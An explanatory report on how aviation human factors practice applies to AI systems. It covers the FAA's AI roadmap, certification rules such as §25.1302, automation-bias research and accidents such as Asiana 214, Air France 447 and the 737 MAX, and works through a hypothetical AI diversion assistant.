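# Human Factors for AI in Aviation: When Existing Automation Practice Is Enough and When AI Needs Separate Treatment

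## What does it mean to treat AI as automation?

Human factors is the study and design of work, equipment and training to fit people's abilities and limits. In aviation, much of the discipline concerns automation, in which hardware and software perform a function instead of a person. Pilots and air traffic controllers have supervised automation for decades, and they and others have developed principles for designing displays and alerts, ways of evaluating them, and training in when to step in. Some newer systems rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and regulators have had to decide how far existing practice is adequate for the people who use them.

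The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, wants problems between people and automation handled "as human factors and automation issues, and not as AI issues". Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in summer 2024, makes an exception for cases where AI introduces "risks that might not be present with other types of automation". The agency reasons that aviation already has design principles, evaluation methods and training for people who work with automation, and should apply them.

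This rule is part of a broader principle that AI should enter aviation through existing safety requirements, processes and methods except where these prove inadequate. The broader principle requires a finding that existing methods are inadequate before making an exception, but the human factors rule, read literally, requires only a plausible difference in risk between AI and other automation to start a separate inquiry. However, the roadmap is a strategy document, not a regulation, and it contains no procedure for deciding when the exception applies.

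### The rule in the cockpit

An autothrottle moves the thrust levers for the pilot, in one mode to hold a selected speed and in another to set a fixed thrust for the climb. A pilot who wrongly believes that the speed mode is active may let the aircraft slow down without noticing. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the autothrottle's control equations with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on recorded flight data. The pilot still has to know which mode is active, what the levers will do next and how to take over. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) lists problems of this kind for automation in general: modes that pilots find hard to manage, over-reliance, and too little practice at the tasks that the automation normally performs. None of these problems depends on how the software was developed. The presumption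 that AI can be treated as automation therefore holds here, and the manufacturer should apply what it already knows about mode displays and pilot training.

In *I'm Here to Learn*, Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on AI, describes to Adams a use of image recognition to identify airports, so that a pilot does not land at the wrong one in a city such as Houston, which has two large ones. Suppose that such a system has learned from thousands of images, but hardly any show snow on the ground because snow is rare in Houston. One snowy morning, it identifies the wrong airport even though no part or sensor has failed. A conventional system that compares the aircraft's satellite position with a database can also be wrong, but its designer can list the causes in the pilot's manual, such as a lost signal or an outdated entry. The designer of the learned system may not know which scenes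 will cause errors.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describes two open problems with the technology. It is hard to detect unintended behaviour in rare conditions, and hard to demonstrate acceptable performance on data unlike the training data. A pilot deciding when to doubt the camera system therefore lacks information that a pilot using the satellite system has, so this may be a case where AI needs separate treatment.

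### Automation, AI and teaming

The FAA attaches automation to tasks and not to whole aircraft. In its 2025 framework the FAA separates control tasks, such as holding a speed, from information tasks, such as calculating fuel, and sorts automation into four categories by what remains for the pilot:

- *Assistive* automation helps with a task that it cannot perform alone.
- *Supervised* automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to take over.
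- *Alternative* automation needs no supervision while it runs, but the pilot can still do the task and may have to when conditions exceed what the automation can handle.
- *Autonomous* automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task.

This scheme classifies automation regardless of the technique behind it. AI could in principle fall into any of the four categories, and so could a programmed system, meaning one whose behaviour designers wrote as explicit rules or equations.

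Most of the AI now entering aircraft comes from machine learning, which sets a system's behaviour from data or practice instead of written rules. Collision avoidance has already moved from written rules to machine learning. According to the FAA, designers built the logic of the older system, TCAS, around encounter scenarios, while the latest standard, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models derived from machine learning. Both systems give the pilot an instruction to climb or descend.

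The FAA also distinguishes learned AI from learning AI, which affects how each is approved. Learned AI finishes its training before approval and stays fixed in service. Its manufacturer may collect flight data and retrain it, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so nobody can qualify every version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The agency gives learning AI a lower priority and in 2024 expected it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

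The operator here is the pilot, controller or other person who uses the system, though the FAA often uses the word for airlines. In human-machine teaming, a person and an automated system share tasks toward a common goal. Specialists disagree about whether "team" is the right word, and the FAA advises against the term.

### How an aircraft system gains approval

A manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before a new system flies with passengers. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) outlines how Part 21 of the US aviation regulations governs the approval of aircraft types, while Part 25 sets the airworthiness standards for transport airplanes, which include airliners. The system must perform its intended function, defined by a specific statement of what it is for and how its operator is to use it, and it must not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The manufacturer identifies how the system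 could fail and assigns each failure to one of five classes by its effect. Each class corresponds to a design assurance level, from E up to A, which sets how rigorous development must be. Bentley (2024) explains the two mildest classes, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a major failure, and the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2023) gives the current definition of a catastrophic one.

| Failure class | Effect | Level |
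|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | The airplane can do all it could before, and the crew has no extra work | E |
| Minor | Safety falls slightly at most; the crew can easily do what the failure requires | D |
| Major | Safety margins, or the crew's ability to cope with adverse conditions, fall significantly | C |
| Hazardous | Safety margins fall by a large amount, short of catastrophe | B |
| Catastrophic | Several people die, usually with the loss of the airplane | A |

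For software, the level determines how much a developer must do under DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the standard sets objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that shows a developer has met them. The appropriate level also depends on the kind of aircraft. The FAA considers that level D may be appropriate on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

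Safety assessments already take people into account. The FAA's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) carries out an instruction from Congress that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. But a design assurance level measures care in development, and software built to level A can still drive a display that confuses its reader. The FAA also concedes that traditional methods of assessing failures leave out the range of pilot behaviour and performance. Existing practice is therefore incomplete for conventional automation as well as for AI.

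When a project has novel features, the FAA and the manufacturer can agree on project-specific criteria in an issue paper. If existing rules do not adequately cover those features, the FAA can write a special condition, which is a requirement for that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case with machine learning. Collins wanted to replace an algorithm that recommended cruise altitudes with a compact neural network that needed far less computation. The company chose this function because it was low-risk, since the network only advises, the pilot decides, and the function is classified at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and the conditions for its use, an account of the training data and process, and test results, and the two sides agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. The new questions concerned the network. The pilot sees a suggested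 altitude and could rely on it too heavily, as with the older algorithm.

Several parties share responsibility. Manufacturers design and produce systems that perform their intended function, pilots fly safely with the systems they have, and airlines provide pilots with procedures and training. Air traffic services use their own automation to keep aircraft apart. In the United States, the FAA both provides these services and regulates the industry. The European regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published its first AI roadmap in 2020. EASA grades AI by how much authority it has and sets additional human factors objectives for AI that does more than the simplest assistance. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies' leaders now plan regular reviews of certification and flight deck automation.

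### Where the rule came from and how far it reaches

The FAA's roadmap grew out of a complaint about certification. In March 2022, a subcommittee of the agency's Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee met to discuss aircraft safety. *Subcommittee Report*, by its chair (McVenes, 2022), found that industry needed guidance on AI in safety-critical uses and that the FAA had no plan to publish any. The subcommittee asked for a phased roadmap showing the order in which the FAA would issue guidance on certifying systems at the various design assurance levels, handling different kinds of training and test data, and updating models in systems already approved.

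Operators do not appear in that request, but elsewhere in the same report the subcommittee asked the FAA's human factors, medical and flight standards staff to plan jointly for technology that monitors the pilot's own state, such as fatigue. It expected such systems, some of them using AI, to interact with pilots' physiology and psychology "in new and potentially intrusive ways". The advisers who prompted the roadmap were therefore already considering a technology that might be an exception to its later rule.

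The FAA at first pointed to its work with NASA on autonomy. The subcommittee was not satisfied. In a reply reproduced in Pham (2023), *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*, it said that autonomy and AI are different, since conventional software can run an autonomous operation and an AI system may simply advise a crew. It added that companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products while certification remained uncertain. Pham presented a work plan in February 2023. According to Pham (2024), *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, writing began that May, and the agency discussed the roadmap with industry in October 2023 and March 2024. In his interview with Adams, Pham recalled inviting standards organisations and associations of manufacturers and engineers. His list was incomplete, but it is consistent with the roadmap's content, which covers software assurance in far more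 depth than the people who use the software.

The FAA's head of aviation safety signed the roadmap on 23 July 2024. The Air Current reported that the agency quietly released it at an experts' meeting the next day, and Pham dates the official release to August.

Its main purpose is to assure the safety of AI in aircraft and related systems for inflight operations, which Pham narrows to onboard software. The FAA excludes the ethics of AI and the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, and mentions air traffic management only as an area where AI might improve safety. Applying the rule to a controller's workstation therefore extends it by analogy. The agency was preparing a separate strategy for its internal uses of AI, which raise similar questions. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that House Democrats asked in November 2026 for details of safety testing,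 staff training and oversight for the FAA's SMART system.

No later version appears to have replaced the roadmap as of early December 2026, although the FAA planned to update it periodically. In its September 2025 framework, the FAA still cited the roadmap and described AI-based systems as "a form of automation", which if anything strengthens the presumption. The roadmap also scheduled more detailed policy, with two draft policies on AI in certification due by the end of 2024 and papers on specific uses due in early 2026. The FAA's web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, last updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts, which does not show whether the agency had finished those documents or delayed them.

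### Two ways to misapply it

Labeling a system as AI can lead a manufacturer to treat a familiar problem as new and overlook hazards that aviation specialists already know how to find. The company with the neural autothrottle, for example, might spend time and money researching pilots' trust in AI while leaving its mode display dangerously ambiguous, a fault that an experienced evaluator would look for first.

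The opposite mistake is to miss a problem that really is new. Existing evaluations test for the problems that earlier automation caused. The airport recogniser could pass them all, with a clear display, well-trained pilots and good results in every scenario its designers thought of, and still fail in the snow.

The FAA's own view of machine learning gives reason to take this second mistake seriously. On its web page *Technical Discipline*, the agency accepts that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In the roadmap, it adds that analysts may be unable to identify a learned system's anomalous behaviour in advance. Yet it also wants pilots to have a solid understanding of how their automation works and malfunctions. Pilots get that understanding largely from manuals and courses, which draw on what the designer knows. If the designer cannot list the malfunctions,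 the gap in software assurance also becomes a gap in what pilots know.

Both mistakes are possible with a single product. The airport recogniser needs an alert that pilots notice and understand, which is an old problem. It may also fail in ways that nobody can describe to pilots, and that problem may be new. Each problem therefore has to be considered separately. The roadmap's questions about what is unique to AI and whether existing rules need changing are about the engineering process, so whoever evaluates the pilot's side has to work out the equivalent questions.

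## What has aviation already learned about people and automation?

Evaluators need to know the old problems to recognise new ones. Many of the old problems appeared when computer-driven displays and flight management computers replaced rows of dials in airliners, mostly during the 1980s. These "glass cockpits", which ran on programmed systems, at first led to a spate of "automation-assisted accidents", according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

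Researchers and accident investigators have described several ways people and automation fail together. Pilots may be wrong about which mode is active, stop checking the automation, follow its advice despite better evidence against it, or lose track of the flight while the automation is in control. Their workload may also fall further when it is already low, then rise sharply in an emergency.

### Bainbridge's ironies

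Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why such problems should be expected, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that when designers regard people as unreliable and automate as much as possible, operators get whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job. Usually the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

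An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill, which fades without use, and a current understanding of what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that understanding. Someone who has only been monitoring may have to act without it. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual from an operator who has had little practice.

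Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments on vigilance, argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task" when a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, because the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

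She recommended that automation should fail obviously. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she recommended that the computer make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also suggested that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge drew on scattered studies and did not test her argument as a whole. Some of her evidence favoured automation. In work she cited by Ephrath and Young, people performed better by hand when controlling one thing, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Her paper is therefore a poor argument for removing automation, but it does explain how automation changes the work left to people. Later experiments and accidents give some idea of how serious the effects are.

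### Mode confusion and Asiana 214

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and the target it is set to reach or hold. In mode confusion, the pilot believes one mode is active while the aircraft is in another. This happens easily because modes can change without the pilot selecting them, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or the pilot moves another control. Often the only sign of the change is a short label on a display. The pilot then waits for the automation to do something it will not do in its current mode.

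On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, were too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying, who was still gaining experience on the 777, selected a mode in which the autopilot flies towards the altitude set on its control panel. The panel was set to 3,000 feet, the altitude the crew would climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a hold mode, in which it left the levers where they were and no longer controlled speed.

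The pilot thought the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. Its speed fell to about 103 knots, below the target of 137, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted until it was too late to climb away. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The autothrottle had worked as designed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had mismanaged the descent and failed to monitor their speed. It also found that contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. So the hazard in the neural autothrottle example had already contributed to a fatal accident with a conventional autothrottle. In its 2025 framework, the FAA recommends reducing the number of modes, settings and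 combinations a pilot has to manage, and making the system's behaviour predictable to the pilot.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency in monitoring means checking automation too little because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this complacency harms performance. The study's 40 participants flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

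After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. This refines Bainbridge's point about vigilance. Participants could watch the system for a whole session, but when they had other work, they seem to have shifted their attention away from the part that behaved consistently. That is often a sensible way to divide attention, which makes complacency hard to eliminate. An evaluation in which pilots only have to monitor a new system will therefore probably underestimate complacency.

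Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error when they use an automated aid. In errors of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. In errors of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds of error with 80 students, which she also published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

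The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and it gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, but their group still did better overall because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. A manufacturer who looked only at total performance would see an improvement and miss the new errors. The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

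Skitka then looked for remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction, or telling students that they must verify. Students who had the two errors explained to them beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

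The participants were students at a desktop simulation, so the numbers should not be read as error rates for airline crews. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even her best-informed group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

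### Out of the loop

A pilot who flies by hand constantly sees how the aircraft responds. With the autopilot on, the pilot has to look for that information and may fall out of the control loop, losing track of what the aircraft is doing and why. This may do no harm until the automation disconnects.

This suggests that more automation improves ordinary performance but makes failures worse. Human factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe testing for it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given stage of the work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action.

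The meta-analysis measured how consistently performance rose or fell as automation increased, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation generally helped, but −0.34 when people suddenly had to do the task by hand. Awareness of the situation also declined, at −0.29, though the individual studies varied a good deal.

The trade-off looked sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the figures were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual control. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, since only two of the six experiments appear to have measured it. It is still reasonable to advise designers to leave operators some part in deciding what to do where they may have to take over.

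Most of the 18 experiments used students, and critics doubted that the effect would hold in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve had failed in that study while the automated aid kept working, so operators never had to cope with losing the automation. The study also did not measure routine performance, and operators rated themselves as more out of the loop with more automation. The valve objection is strong, and it means the experiment cannot refute the effect. But it does not show that the effect holds for experts, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question.

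Similarly, automation can reduce a pilot's workload in cruise, when it is already low, and increase it when something fails, because the pilot then has to diagnose the automation as well as fly. But automation can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cited a study in which pilots reported planning further ahead during an aircraft emergency with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. This benefit depends on the autopilot working throughout the emergency.

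### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French accident investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer matched. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

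The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and left its safe range of flight in less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The speed displays had recovered long before then, and none had been wrong for much more than a minute.

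Several features of the automation made the situation harder for the pilots to understand. The aircraft displayed no message that the measured speeds disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and returned several times in different modes. At times the bars indicated nose up, and BEA thought the pilot probably followed them. The stall warning was also an unreliable guide to recovery. The computers rejected readings of the wing's angle whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning could stop while the aircraft was still deeply stalled.

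The crew also made serious errors. They noticed they had lost their airspeed readings but never began the procedure for it, and neither had practised that procedure or manual flying at high altitude. Their simulator sessions had covered stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

The certification safety assessment had classed the loss of airspeed information as "major", the middle of the five failure classes, because it assumed that pilots would keep control, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. BEA found that these assumptions did not hold in the accident. It added that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, and that the industry's reporting systems had not detected this. The assumptions could therefore have been tested against those incidents before the accident.

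### The 737 MAX and assumptions about pilots

A similar assumption contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

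Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, counter it at once with the controls and, if it continued, cut power to the stabiliser motor using an existing procedure. It therefore classed the failure as major. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The NTSB examined this reasoning in September 2019. Boeing had tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and not the faulty sensor behind it, so Boeing did not assess everything the fault would do in the cockpit. On the accident flights, the same sensor fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to pick out one problem among several that seemed unrelated.

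The response Boeing expected was possible. When the same fault occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A safety case must show that an ordinary crew will respond correctly and dependably, and one success with an extra pilot could not show that.

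The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, they account for all the alerts and indications the failure may cause. It also asked for better ways to test such assumptions. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to override it. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law called for safety assessments to use realistic pilot response times and required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command. It led to the FAA's 2024 guidance on documenting response times.

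### The 2013 review of flight path systems

Many of these weaknesses were documented before the MAX entered service. In September 2013 a joint working group of the FAA and industry published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a review of accidents, incident reports and observations of normal flights. It found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. They still confused autopilot modes and made mistakes programming flight management computers, despite years of improvements in design and training. The group also found gaps in pilots' manual flying and in their knowledge of the systems they used.

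Its other main finding, however, was that pilots routinely deal with equipment faults, changed clearances and unexpected conditions, and that the aviation system depends on them to do so. Accident reports rarely record these successes, and laboratory studies of automation failures are not designed to measure them. A list of human errors is therefore a bad guide to how much safety would improve if automation took over more of the pilot's work.

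The review recommended better design, but much of it dealt with training, procedures and how airlines tell pilots to use automation. That fits the accidents, in which crews had not learned how a confusing system behaved. It also limits what evaluators can infer from a poor result with a new system. Pilots who trust an AI adviser too much, miss its failures or struggle to take over from it are doing what other operators have done with programmed automation for decades. To show that AI is different, an evaluator would need evidence that the effect is larger than with a comparable programmed system, has a different cause, or persists after measures that work on ordinary automation.

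## How do existing cockpit design rules and evaluations apply to an AI system?

Regulators have written many of these lessons into the rules for cockpit design. The most general rule is section 25.1302, which covers installed equipment that pilots of transport airplanes use from their seats. EASA adopted it in 2007 and the FAA in 2013, in almost the same words. Neither version mentions AI, so an AI system has to comply like any other equipment.

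Suppose a thunderstorm has closed both an airliner's destination and its planned alternate. The two pilots need another airport within fuel range that has acceptable weather and a long enough runway. The airline would also like it to have maintenance staff and onward connections for passengers. A manufacturer offers an AI assistant, installed in the cockpit and trained on past diversions, that ranks the three best airports and leaves the choice to the pilots. This assistant and the numbers in its evaluation below are invented, although a European research project has built a similar prototype.

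### The flight deck rule, paragraph by paragraph

The US rule, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), begins by requiring the manufacturer to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with its intended function. The equipment must meet this standard both on its own and in combination with the rest of the cockpit. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) describes an accepted way to comply. It lets manufacturers assume trained pilots, but warns that relying on training to compensate for a design known to cause errors is often inappropriate.

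Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information that pilots need for those tasks. If the pilots are supposed to check the assistant's ranking of three airports, they need the runway length, weather and expected fuel on arrival for each airport, as well as its name.

Paragraph (b) is about whether pilots can use what the manufacturer provides. Information must be clear and suitably precise, and pilots must be able to reach it in a way that fits how urgently and how often they need it. Pilots rarely divert, but when they do they may be short of time, so they should not have to go through several menus to reach the assistant. Where safety depends on it, pilots must also be able to see the effects of their actions. If selecting an airport sends a new route to the flight management computer, the display must make that obvious.

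Paragraph (c) requires a system's "operationally-relevant behavior" to be predictable and unambiguous, and to let the pilots intervene. The FAA uses this phrase for the system's behaviour as pilots perceive it, which depends on the displays and controls as well as the software. Pilots should know what the system is doing and why, and what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. They need to know its limitations and how to use it, but not its code.

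A neural network can therefore comply even though no pilot could follow its calculations. For example, the pilots could learn that the assistant updates its ranking when the weather changes, and that they can reject the list and choose their own airport. The assistant's limitations are harder to explain because, as with the airport recogniser, the manufacturer may not know when it will be wrong.

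The FAA exempts systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as electronic engine controls, from paragraph (c). The exemption therefore depends on whether pilots have to work with the system. A neural network inside an engine controller could be exempt even though a simple programmed adviser would not be.

Paragraph (d) accepts that well-trained pilots make mistakes with well-designed equipment. As far as practicable, the equipment must help them manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The FAA lists several ways to do this:

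- Pilots can detect the error or recover from it. The assistant could draw the new route on the map and offer a cancel button.
- The effects are evident and the flight can still continue safely.
- The design discourages the error, for instance by asking the pilots to confirm a selection.
- The system blocks the error or its effects. The assistant could refuse a fuel figure larger than the tanks can hold.

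The US rule excludes errors of manual flying skill, malicious or reckless acts, and acts under duress. The European version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also excludes manual skill but otherwise assumes only that the crew is "acting in good faith". The FAA intends the same result. It treats ignoring a valid alert in the belief that it is a nuisance as a good-faith error. By the same reasoning, a pilot who accepts the assistant's first choice without checking, because it has always been right before, is also acting in good faith. The designer then has to deal with automation bias under the existing rule.

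### Alerts and assumed responses

Section 25.1322 grades alerts by how soon pilots must notice and respond. A warning is red and requires an immediate response, while a caution is amber or yellow and requires immediate awareness but a later response. The FAA's guidance tells designers to use these colours consistently and limit their use for anything other than alerts, because overuse makes alerts less noticeable. The assistant should not show an airport in red merely because it ranked last. If the assistant loses its weather data, the pilots need to know, but probably do not need a warning. A programmed assistant would raise the same issues.

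Existing guidance has gaps whether or not a system uses AI. Holder (2024), in *FAA REDAC Subcommittee on Human Factors Findings and Recommendations*, reported that an FAA advisory subcommittee considered guidance on cockpit alerting "woefully out of date". The subcommittee also found no policy or guidance for automatic takeoff, which manufacturers were proposing to add through software changes. A manufacturer that follows existing practice may therefore find little guidance in these areas.

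Section 25.1309, the basis of the system safety assessment, requires that pilots receive information about unsafe conditions and be able to correct them. How the manufacturer classifies a failure also depends on what it assumes pilots will do. If the assistant's screen goes blank, the pilots can look for an airport as they do today, so the failure is probably minor. If the assistant ranks an unsuitable airport first with no sign of trouble, the failure might also be minor, provided the pilots check the runway, weather and fuel before they commit. If they do not check, they could try to land on a runway that is too short, and the same fault could belong in a much more severe class.

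Boeing's classification of MCAS relied on a prediction of this kind, and the industry has since given such predictions more attention. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the human factors recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents. Its topics for improvement included assumptions about crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots. iFairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* describes an EASA memorandum that gives manufacturers a method for validating such assumptions, including those about how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. The assistant's manufacturer could use this method without changing it for AI. Many of Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, so the manufacturer should not take the pilots' checks for granted.

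### Stating the intended function

Applying these rules and evaluations depends on knowing what pilots are supposed to do with the system. The FAA therefore wants a statement of intended function detailed enough for it to judge whether the system suits that function and the associated tasks. It gives "enhance situation awareness" as an example of a phrase that needs further explanation. Terrain displays, vertical profile displays and the main flight instruments all improve situation awareness, but in different ways. The phrase does not specify what pilots will decide from the display, so an evaluator cannot determine what would count as failure.

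"Helps pilots make better diversion decisions" would be just as vague. A usable statement for the assistant might read:

> When the pilots ask for it in cruise, the assistant ranks up to three airports that the aircraft can reach with its required fuel reserve intact. For each airport, it shows the runway length, forecast weather, fuel on arrival and main reasons for the ranking. The pilots check the runway, weather and fuel against other sources, then accept an airport or choose their own. The assistant is not for use after an engine failure, a fire or a medical emergency.

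The FAA offers seven questions for testing whether such a statement is specific enough. These include what decisions pilots will make based on the information, what other information they will use with it, and what abilities they need beyond those the regulations already require.

The assistant's statement is weak on the question about other information. If the "other sources" include a tablet that gets its weather from the same feed as the assistant, the two will agree even when the feed is wrong. The manufacturer therefore has to name sources that are independent of the assistant's. Holder's subcommittee raised a related concern about new aircraft. Manufacturers were exploring ways to show data from tablet applications alongside data from approved aircraft systems, and the subcommittee asked for research on how this affects pilots.

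The question about abilities is especially useful for AI because a manufacturer might assume that pilots can sense when a situation is unlike the assistant's training data. Pilots do not learn this for their licences, so the manufacturer would have to state the assumption and show that it holds.

### Planning the evaluation

The manufacturer next lists the crew's tasks. One pilot requests the ranking, reads it, checks it and proposes an airport, while the other flies the aircraft. They then agree on the choice, load the route and ask air traffic control for clearance. The list should include tasks that the assistant changes indirectly. For example, pilots who searched for an airport themselves also learned about the surrounding weather, and may know less about it when the assistant ranks the airports for them.

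The manufacturer and the regulator then agree how closely to examine each feature, based on three properties:

- **Novelty** includes new technology that operates in new ways, new procedures, new ways of interacting with equipment and changes to pilots' tasks. The assistant is novel on at least the first and last of these.
- **Complexity** is judged from the pilot's point of view, for instance by the number of items on a display. Three airports with a few figures each are fairly simple.
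- **Integration** is the extent to which systems depend on one another in ways that affect the crew. The assistant uses fuel, weather and airline data and can send a route to another computer, so it is quite highly integrated.

A simple novel feature usually needs less scrutiny than a complex one. This makes sense for a new knob, but a learned system could get too little scrutiny, because a network with millions of adjustable numbers counts as simple if its display is simple. The novelty criterion can prevent this if the regulator treats the network as a technology that operates in a new way. That decision is a matter of judgement, and EASA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* acknowledges that projects already interpret 25.1302 differently even though they all use the same text.

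The next choice is how to produce the evidence. If the assistant uses the same cursor control as an approved aircraft, in a similar cockpit, a statement of similarity may be enough for that control, but it would not be enough for the ranking. Engineers can analyse whether pilots can see the display and use a mock-up to check reach. The FAA's example of a reach check covers pilots from 1.58 to 1.91 metres tall.

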